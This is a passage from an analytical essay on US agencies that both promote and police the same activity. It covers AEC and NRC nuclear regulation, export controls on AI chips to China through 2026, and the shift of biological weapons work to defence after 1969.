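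Emergency core cooling systems are central to reactor safety. If a large pipe breaks, they are supposed to flood the reactor core with water before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure pushed much of the water out before it reached the mock core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim rules for the systems in June 1971 and opened hearings the following January. The hearings took up 125 days over a year and a half. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, cross-examined the AEC's witnesses, and several of the government's own specialists testified that they doubted the rules their superiors had approved.

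In December 1973 the AEC lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, a modest change that could suggest the original rules were not far wrong. It was more worrying that Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development programme and whose priority was building a breeder reactor, also controlled much of the safety research money. In 1973 the chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from his division. His case is the clearest evidence that the dual mandate damaged protection, because he had to choose between the two missions and had a strong reason to choose the reactor.

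By the late 1960s, however, the pressure came from rising electricity demand, a surge in reactor orders and fear of delay, and had little to do with the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Cold War competition had given the AEC its mission to promote atomic energy, but by then an industry and a congressional committee kept that mission going.

### What the 1974 split fixed

The AEC had already begun separating its regulatory staff from the rest of the agency. It gave them their own director in 1961 and moved them to a separate building in 1963. Congress completed the separation with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the laboratories, reactor development and weapons work, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

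Distrust of the AEC was one reason for the split. Another was the 1973 oil embargo, after which the Nixon administration wanted one agency for all energy research. Putting a nuclear licensing office inside that agency would have made little sense. Relations with the Soviet Union were also fairly relaxed in 1974. This fits the idea that safety protections do better when a rivalry cools, but the oil crisis and the environmental movement explain the timing at least as well.

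The split removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because NRC commissioners had no reactor programme of their own to defend. The agency also got its own safety research office, but it inherited the AEC's staff, rules and habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work.

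The NRC had a purely protective mandate but still deferred to industry. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection for cracks. When the operator shut the plant down in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to limit the owner's costs. No foreign rival was involved, and capture theory explains the case well.

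In 1974 Congress left the weapons plants without an outside regulator. ERDA, and later the Department of Energy, ran the plants and also judged their safety. In 1988, after years of revelations about contamination, Congress set up an outside safety board for the plants, but it could only make recommendations. The plants had the weakest outside oversight in the system for more than forty years, and secrecy made it easier to leave them that way. This suggests that a foreign threat does not protect safety work, since any such effect should have been strongest in the part of the system most directly tied to the threat.

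### Fees and the ADVANCE Act

Since 1990 Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, through hourly charges for reviews and annual fees for operating plants. Some critics say a regulator funded by industry will be too friendly to it. Others, including President Trump in a 2025 order, say hourly billing rewards slow reviews. The second complaint is weaker than it looks, because Congress sets the NRC's budget each year. A longer review raises the hourly charges but lowers other companies' annual fees, so the agency has no more to spend.

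The ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2 and President Biden signed in July 2024, brought a larger change. According to the NRC's summary, the act required a new mission statement committing the agency to efficient regulation that would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The old statement, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, required the NRC to "provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". In January 2025 the NRC announced that it now protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

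The new wording makes deployment the means of protection. Taken literally, this is odd, since a regulator sometimes protects people by refusing a licence. Supporters would answer that the word "safe" still limits deployment to what is safe. *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, describes the purpose of the whole act as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy.

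The act does not go as far as creating a dual mandate, because a duty not to limit something unnecessarily is weaker than a duty to promote it, and a regulator could meet it by dropping pointless paperwork. But rivalry was part of the motive. In *Commissioner Marzano's Comments on SECY-24-0083*, a vote on the new wording, Marzano (2025) interpreted the act as Congress recognising a need to "re-establish United States leadership" in nuclear energy. Marzano was a Biden nominee, and the act passed with support from both parties well before the next change of government, so a new president's ideology cannot explain it.

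### The 2025 order and the removal of a commissioner

Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the "domestic and geopolitical costs". The order sets a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024, and directs the NRC to:

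- decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months;
- include "facilitating nuclear power" in its mission, alongside reactor safety;
- cut staff overall, though licensing teams may grow;
- reduce the ACRS to the legal minimum;
- rewrite its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, by 23 November 2026.

The order enforces the licensing deadlines by requiring caps on the hourly fees that the NRC can recover. The agency would lose money immediately if a decision was late, but a careless decision might cause no visible harm for decades. This is the measurement problem in the multitask model, and the government is deliberately rewarding the task that is easy to measure, which is meeting deadlines.

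On 13 June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whom he had appointed in 2020. Hanson, whose term ran to 2029, said Trump had removed him "without cause", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The Washington Examiner noted that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Three Democratic senators, Murray, Whitehouse and Heinrich, objected that the law allows removal only for specific failings such as inefficiency. Even the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that supports nuclear power, warned that arbitrary removals could delay new reactors by making regulation less predictable.

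A separate order from February 2025 also gave the White House a say over the NRC's rules. The agency must submit them to the president's budget office, which reviews the significant ones before publication. According to Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said the 2025 orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this, saying that the agency still makes its own regulatory decisions and would spend more than 18 months on an application if safety required it.

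Nieh may be right about individual licences so far. But the NRC's independence also depends on whether its commissioners expect to be dismissed for refusing the president something important, and since June 2025 they have had good reason to expect it. This loss of independence has partly hollowed out the agency.

### The November 2026 deadline

In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to have the rules ready by 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). They finished some, but by September the agency was planning to issue most of the important ones in 2027. The dates below for unfinished rules come from *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports reform.

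| Rule | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Agency procedure, removal of outdated rules, freedom of information | Final between November 2025 and March 2026 |
| Use of reactor test data from the Departments of Energy and War | Final in October 2026 |
| Faster hearings on disputed licences | Final in October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the ACRS | Announced as a direct final rule in November 2026 |
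| Security requirements; microreactors | Expected in January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews; radiation protection; reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Expected in February 2027 |

Fifteen of the 28 rules in the timeline that carry the order's number had expected final dates after the deadline. One is the 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing that the NRC proposed in July. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) called it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. White House review may have caused some of the delay. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance found that this review averaged 70 days per NRC rule, and a rule normally goes through it twice, before and after public comment.

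The final rules are mostly meant to speed up licensing. Hearings on disputed licences will now start while staff are still reviewing the application, and the NRC aims to finish most within about a year. The standards for getting a licence stay the same, according to the agency's announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Applicants who use government test data must still explain how their reactor differs from the one the government tested (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

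The ACRS rule matters more for safety than it may appear to. The committee gives the commissioners a second opinion, which the AEC overrode in 1956. Under the new rule, its reviews will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, a phrase taken from Trump's order. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in the announcement that Newsroom America carried. A small committee probably should spend its time on new designs, but if somebody has to decide in advance which issues are routine, the committee could miss a serious problem in a familiar design. The cooling problem of the early 1970s concerned a standard system that the AEC had already approved in many plants.

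Rivalry is only one of several explanations for the 2025 changes. Trump cited dependence on geopolitical rivals and wanted American "dominance" of the world nuclear market, but he also cited jobs and electricity for AI. His administration, which had just taken office, was also firing members of other independent agencies and cutting regulation in fields with no foreign rival. Reactor companies had a lot to gain as well. The 2024 act is better evidence that rivalry changes a regulator's purpose, though it changed the NRC's mandate much less.

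### Whether too much caution costs lives

Supporters of reform have a serious argument, which does not depend on rivals, that delaying reactors can cause deaths. Reactors mostly replace other power plants, and those also kill people. *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal in Europe, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear, mostly from air pollution. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If a regulator delays it by a year, these figures imply about 190 extra deaths if coal fills the gap, or about 22 if gas does.

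Deaths from air pollution don't lead to hearings, and regulators aren't blamed for them. A regulator that considers only reactor accidents will therefore tend to be too cautious from society's point of view. This is a flaw in a purely protective mandate and a good reason to make regulators consider the costs of delay.

Critics reply that licensing delays have not kept reactors from being built. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors under its newer combined process. Utilities finished two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and at more than twice the original budget. They abandoned two others in South Carolina during construction and never seriously started the other ten. If cost is the main obstacle, faster licensing saves fewer lives than calculated, though slow or unpredictable regulation can also raise construction costs. The deaths from delay also shrink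 toward zero if wind or solar power would have supplied the electricity instead.

The NRC has also become faster without the new rules. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), it reviewed a construction permit for the reactor developer TerraPower in 18 months instead of the planned 27. The Alliance credits project management and clear communication for recent improvements. Trump's order may have added urgency, but the example makes it harder to argue that faster reviews require weaker safety rules.

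The dispute over radiation is about how to estimate the harm from small doses. The NRC has long used the linear no-threshold model, which treats harm as proportional to dose, however small the dose. A common estimate is a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert (a unit of radiation dose), so giving a million people one thousandth of a sievert each would cause 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 deaths. If there is a safe threshold above that dose, the same exposure would cause none. In his order, Trump dismissed the model as unscientific, but in 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon it, relying on advice from radiation protection bodies. The effect of such small doses is too hard to detect for either side to prove its case directly, so it is reasonable to ask how much to spend avoiding them. However, the government's attitude changed much more between 2021 and 2025 than the science did.

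Critics also argue that a bad accident would hurt the industry far more than slow licensing does. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and burned more gas and coal for years. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists saw Hanson's dismissal as another move to undermine the agency that guards against such disasters. Some reformers share part of this worry. Greenwald (2026), testifying to Congress for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, praised the NRC's progress but stressed the need to protect regulatory integrity and public trust.

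Counting the deaths caused by delaying reactors would improve decisions about them, but it requires a regulator that can say honestly when a particular reactor is not safe enough. Firing commissioners and capping fees do not improve the counting.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-linked body in Vienna, has combined both missions since 1957 and has never split. It grew out of a speech Eisenhower gave in December 1953, during the rivalry that also produced the 1954 Act. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes.

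The protective side of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has grown. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both promoted, required other members to accept the agency's inspections. The two superpowers were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and together they gave the inspectors powers that neither could have given them alone. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, governments agreed on a stronger model for inspections. This work, which the IAEA calls safeguards, is now the largest item in its regular budget.

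The IAEA's two missions, promoting civilian nuclear technology and checking that it is not used for weapons, also compete less than the AEC's did. Promotion helped secure inspections, because countries without nuclear weapons accepted them partly in return for access to civilian technology. The IAEA does not own or license reactors, and its inspectors do not have to choose between opening a plant on time and keeping it safe. It has less power to prevent accidents, because its safety standards are mostly advisory and national governments keep control. Its record is therefore evidence that promotion can coexist with checks on weapons use, but much weaker evidence about whether one agency can both promote reactors and decide if they are safe to run.

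## Export control agencies, from 1949 to today

Unlike the split of the Atomic Energy Commission, the push to separate export control from trade promotion came in one of the tensest years of the Cold War, 1983. The same agency licensed sensitive exports and promoted trade, and Congress separated the two functions because it thought the controls were too weak. In this case, then, rivalry strengthened export control. But both functions stayed in the Commerce Department under one secretary, which has mattered a good deal since 2025.

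### How a licence works

American controls on "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, start with the Commerce Control List, which describes machine tools, chips, chemicals, software and much else in technical detail. (The State Department licenses weapons separately.) An exporter checks whether a product is on the list and whether it needs a licence for the destination country. Some unlisted products also need a licence because of the buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that cannot receive certain American goods without one.

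An exporter applies for a license to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS shares applications with the Defense, State and Energy Departments. Under a 1995 executive order, these departments have 30 days to recommend approving or denying an application. If they disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce decides. A department that loses can appeal to a more senior committee, then to cabinet members and finally to the president.

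Many approvals come with conditions, such as a ban on resale, and another department may have agreed to a sale only because of those conditions. Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended in 2025 that Commerce consult the other departments before changing or removing them.

The regulations also set the starting point for officials reviewing an application. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant has to show why the sale should be an exception. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each sale without that presumption. BIS can switch from one to the other by changing a few lines of text, as it did in January 2026 for some of the most sensitive exports it controls.

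### From the 1949 Act to a separate bureau

The National Academies' history of American export controls begins with a wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The Export Control Act of 1949 created a lasting peacetime system. It let the president restrict exports to keep scarce goods at home, support foreign policy or protect national security. The Commerce Department ran the licensing.

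American controls would have achieved little if Soviet buyers could get the same machines from West Germany. The United States and its allies therefore set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on common lists of controlled items, and a government that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed the others' consent. The Americans usually wanted stricter lists than the Europeans, who had more trade with the East to lose.

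In 1969, as tensions eased, Congress replaced the 1949 Act with an Export Administration Act that encouraged trade as well as controlling it. At the start of 1980, a reorganisation put export promotion, export control and trade policy into one agency, the International Trade Administration (ITA), so an official deciding whether to block a sale had the same boss as colleagues whose job was to increase sales.

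The arrangement did not last, because the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan and American officials were learning how much Western technology it had acquired. The Senate Banking Committee's *Export Administration Act Amendments of 1983* (1983) reported congressional dissatisfaction with licensing and enforcement. In February 1983, senators from both parties, including Jake Garn, William Proxmire and Sam Nunn, introduced a bill for an Office of Strategic Trade, which would have taken export control out of the Commerce Department.

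Congress settled for a smaller change in 1985, creating an under secretary for export administration. On 1 October 1987, the licensing and enforcement work moved from ITA to a new Bureau of Export Administration. The 1985 law also set stricter standards for imposing controls on foreign policy grounds, according to the National Security Council memo *Criteria* (1987). Exporters, who had lost sales to measures such as the 1980 grain embargo, had lobbied for limits on these controls. The Senate Banking Committee described its aim as both strengthening and streamlining the system.

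The idea that a threat protects safety work fits this episode best of the explanations compared earlier. Goal displacement or capture may explain why licensing had been weak, but neither explains why Congress acted when it did. The best-known scandal of the period became public in 1987, too late to have caused the law. A Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which could make quieter submarine propellers.

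### Looser controls after the Cold War

CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia. Members agree on lists of controlled goods and exchange information, but none can veto another's sales. The Clinton administration let companies export much faster computers without individual licences. In 1996 it moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, as the industry preferred.

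Congress soon reversed the satellite decision. After investigators looked into whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, a 1998 law returned satellites to the State Department. Evidently many legislators still thought of Commerce as the exporters' department, even though separate agencies had handled control and promotion for more than ten years.

The bureau's legal position was also weak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, the act first expired in 1989, and Congress kept extending it for short periods, the last of which ended in August 2001. Presidents kept the licensing system going under emergency powers by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. Export control therefore had no proper statutory basis between 2001 and 2018. Falling rivalry and industry lobbying would both predict looser controls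 in the 1990s, so evidence from that decade does not favor either explanation.

The Bureau of Export Administration became the Bureau of Industry and Security in April 2002 by a departmental order, without an act of Congress. Kenneth Juster, who ran it, wanted a name that would "reflect more accurately the broad scope of the agency's responsibilities", according to FreightWaves' *U.S. COMMERCE DEPARTMENT RENAMES BXA*. Those responsibilities included "defense trade advocacy", which means helping American arms companies win foreign orders. In a 2001 speech, the bureau's head had already described its mission as protecting national and economic security while "seeking to further U.S. economic interests". The wording was more explicit by 2019, when the bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2020* included "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" in the mission.

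Under both Bush and Trump, the bureau had promotional language in its mission and a small promotional role, so similar language today is weak evidence of a recent change.

### The 2018 Act and the chip controls

A growing rivalry with China again strengthened the protective mandate in 2018, when the Export Control Reform Act gave the controls a permanent legal basis. Congress passed the act as part of the annual defence bill, with support from both parties, mainly because members feared that China was acquiring American technology. The act also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed new controls.

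The act also treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, on the reasoning that leadership requires companies that can compete abroad. Officials must consider this when they impose controls. This requirement is weaker than a duty to promote exports, so it doesn't create a dual mandate, but it gives officials a legal argument for approving sales.

Another episode in 2018 showed that the president had considerable power over export controls, whatever the statute said. In April the bureau banned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American components because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. Trump intervened after talking to President Xi, and the ban ended in July, once ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine and put $400 million in escrow. Trump had treated the bureau's law enforcement case partly as a subject for negotiation.

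The chip controls of October 2022 were the Bureau of Industry and Security's largest expansion of export controls in decades. In a later rule, the bureau summarised them as covering advanced computing chips, supercomputers and equipment for making semiconductors, and it cited Chinese military and surveillance uses of AI. The controls applied to ordinary companies in China as well as to the army, on the reasoning that chips sold to a company could easily end up in military use.

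One of the main thresholds in 2022 was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing weaker ones for China. The bureau tightened the rules in 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

These controls were protective, but the government also wanted to stay ahead. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said a few weeks earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

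### Money and staff

For most of the 2010s the bureau had about 400 positions, and its budget barely kept up with inflation. The right-hand column below is adjusted for consumer prices, assuming 3% inflation in 2026.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $100 million | $148 million |
| 2020 | $128 million | $159 million |
| 2022 | $141 million | $155 million |
| 2023 | $191 million | $202 million |
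| 2025 | $191 million | $191 million |
| 2026 | $235 million | $228 million |

Between 2010 and 2022, the bureau's real funding rose by about 5% while licence applications went from roughly 22,000 a year to roughly 40,000. By 2022 it therefore had about 40% less money per application, even though concern about China had been growing quickly. Real funding then rose by almost half between 2022 and 2026. The bureau's budget also grew relative to that of ITA, the promotional agency it had left in 1987, from about 22% of ITA's budget in 2010 to about 31% in 2024, though ITA also enforces trade law.

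In March 2025, the second Trump administration's budget office blocked about $20 million of the bureau's money, more than a tenth of its budget, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). By May the administration was asking for a large increase. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that a House bill would provide $303 million for 2026. Congress enacted $235 million, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). A House bill for 2027 also includes an increase.

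The 2027 request would fund 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 positions for finding leads and prosecuting cases, and 38 specialised engineers. Without these 385 positions the bureau would have at most 692, so enforcement would account for most of the planned growth. This is strong evidence against conversion, at least in the staff's daily work.

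The law firm also expected the extra money to make more "Section 232" tariffs likely. Under a 1962 law, the bureau investigates whether imports threaten national security, and the president can then impose tariffs. This work is justified as protecting national security, but it mainly benefits domestic producers of goods such as steel. It is the clearest case of industrial policy inside the bureau itself, and Congress gave the government that power decades before the rivalry with China.

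### Chip sales to China for a share of the revenue

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. For those 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

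Policy on sales to China changed even faster. The administration stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, he said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share.

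This raised two legal problems. The 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government responded in January 2026 with a tariff and a new export rule. Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. The next day, a rule in the Federal Register moved exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only if they shipped from the United States. Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips, so chips bound for China would first enter the United States, where the government could collect the tariff.

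The rule requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of each shipment, which is a security reason for bringing the chips into the country. Buyers must screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, which is plainly protective. But the exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of its shipments to American customers. If Nvidia sold a million H200s at home, it could sell 500,000 to China, or a third of the combined total.

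The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold, and the new limit for case-by-case review is 21,000. The Federal Register notice still lists national security as the rule's main benefit, on the grounds that American leadership in AI is valuable for security.

By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved licences to sell 879,868 of these chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Defense Department has linked to the Chinese military.

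Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported in July that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping them. If every approved chip had shipped at an illustrative price of $25,000, a 25% charge would have raised about $5.5 billion, or 23 times the bureau's budget. The money would have gone to the Treasury, so the bureau had no direct stake in it, but the president had a fiscal reason to want approvals.

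There is some evidence of pressure on licensing staff. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. A bureau spokesperson told the Associated Press that the January rule had added significant security requirements. Both accounts could be true, since a strict rule does not help much if staff have too little time to apply it.

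### Bargaining tool or security measure?

One interpretation is that the government has turned export controls into a tool for trade negotiations and industrial policy. Another is that selling China good chips, but not the best ones, serves security better than refusing to sell. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the second argument in July 2025, when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

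There is a serious argument for keeping China dependent on American chips. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write software for Nvidia's system, and moving it elsewhere is expensive. Buying from Nvidia also denies Huawei revenue that it would use to improve its own chips. If the two countries came close to war, the United States could stop supplies and updates, but a China that had already been cut off for ten years would have no American supply left to lose. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) noted that some in the industry also say controls push China to innovate and deprive American companies of a huge market.

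Critics of the sales reply that the harm comes before any benefit. A Chinese laboratory can train models on the chips as soon as they arrive, while the leverage is useful only if an American president later cuts off supply, against the wishes of companies that by then depend on the sales. The Chinese government also recognises the risk of relying on American chips. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 and has subsidised domestic chips for years. Refusing to sell might speed up this effort, but selling seems unlikely to end it.

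The government's choices fit the dependence argument poorly. A seller who wanted dependent customers would keep supplies steady and prices low. Instead, the administration cut off the H20 and restored it within three months, which taught Chinese buyers that American supplies are unreliable. It then added a 25% charge, which makes Chinese alternatives more attractive. So few H200s arrived that nobody has really tested whether selling them would create dependence.

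The timing of recent decisions better fits the view that export controls are used for bargaining. Export controls had become part of the trade negotiations with China by June 2025. In September the bureau extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which closed an obvious gap. In November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce, although nothing suggests that the security risk from Chinese subsidiaries had fallen in those six weeks. The rule protecting American customers' chip supplies also looks like industrial policy.

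But bargaining cannot explain everything the bureau did. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that companies with Chinese parents need licences for advanced chips even if they are based elsewhere, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials disagreed about whether a loophole had ever existed. The Commerce Department also restricted access to two American AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it lifted these limits on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns. A department concerned only with sales would not have imposed these restrictions, because they cost a leading American company business.

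The strictest new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using chips they could not buy by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. That is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) quotes a statement in which the bureau said it wanted to stop anyone getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements".

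On the whole, the president and the commerce secretary have used the controls for bargaining, while the bureau's staff have mostly kept doing protective work. This looks more like partial hollowing out than conversion, because the bureau is gaining money and agents while losing control of the most important decisions.

### One secretary over both missions

The most openly promotional programme belongs to ITA. Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. In its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, the International Trade Administration invited groups of companies to propose packages that American officials would then offer to foreign buyers. It received 78 applications by July 2026. On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia, according to Stan (2026), in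 *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" is "super intelligence".)

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. A bigger problem for the bureau is that, according to Stan, buyers who choose one of the packages get faster export control reviews. A quick review can still be careful, but ITA's choice of companies to promote now influences which applications the bureau handles first.

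The table separates the actions by who took them.

| Date | Action | Who took it | Effect on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule | BIS | Looser |
| August and December 2025 | Announced chip sales for a share of revenue | President | Looser |
| January 2026 | Moved the H200 to case-by-case review | BIS, after the president's decision | Looser |
| May 2026 | Confirmed licences for overseas companies with Chinese parents | BIS | Tighter, or unchanged |
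| November 2026 | Named 33 groups to sell American AI abroad | Commerce Department, through ITA | Faster reviews |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips | BIS | Tighter |

The last two announcements came on the same day. One agency promoted exports while the other restricted them, so the 1987 separation has formally held, but both agencies report to Lutnick.

The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments had all favoured trade restrictions on the company but that only Commerce could impose them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). The regulations let a committee of departments vote to put a company on the Entity List,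 but Commerce chairs the committee and issues the rule that makes the listing take effect.

Commerce acted only after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid allegations of an affair with a Megaspeed executive. Within two weeks, the department issued the rule on remote access and, on 23 November, added Megaspeed to the Entity List. Bessent had his own reasons to blame a cabinet rival, and Commerce may have had legal or investigative reasons to wait. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). Members of the same committee tried in 1983 to take export control away from the Commerce Department.

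## Biological security programmes, from 1969 to today

On 25 November 1969, during the Cold War, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. Over the next few years, the army's weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland turned to protective work. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, kept producing nuclear bombs until Congress abolished it.

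"Defence" covers several kinds of work. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices and equipment that reduce the risk of accidental exposure or release. Biosecurity means protecting dangerous pathogens, and information about them, from theft, misuse and deliberate release. Biodefence means preparing for an attack, mainly with vaccines, drugs, detectors and hospital plans. In a laboratory that stores anthrax, the air filters are biosafety, the checks on who may open the freezer are biosecurity, and the vaccine under development is biodefence.

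Officials often report money for biodefence, biosafety or biosecurity as money for all three, which hides a conflict between biodefence and the other two. Biodefence needs laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, and every such laboratory gives biosafety and biosecurity staff more to guard.

### Fort Detrick after the renunciation

Nixon's advisers told him that biological weapons were of little use to a country that already had nuclear weapons, and that they could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. The United States therefore lost little in its contest with the Soviet Union by giving them up. In the two-task model, the reward for promotion was already low, so an intense rivalry did not prevent a protective mission.

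The army had destroyed its stockpile by 1973. Part of Fort Detrick went to the National Cancer Institute, and an army medical institute, USAMRIID, stayed on to develop vaccines and treatments. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned these weapons for its members but let them keep pathogens for protective purposes. It did not create an inspectorate to check what those purposes were.

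The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines, did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A protective name and mandate hid the weapons programme for almost twenty years, so the names and published mandates of biological programmes deserve less trust than those of most other bodies.

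### A committee that began without a rival

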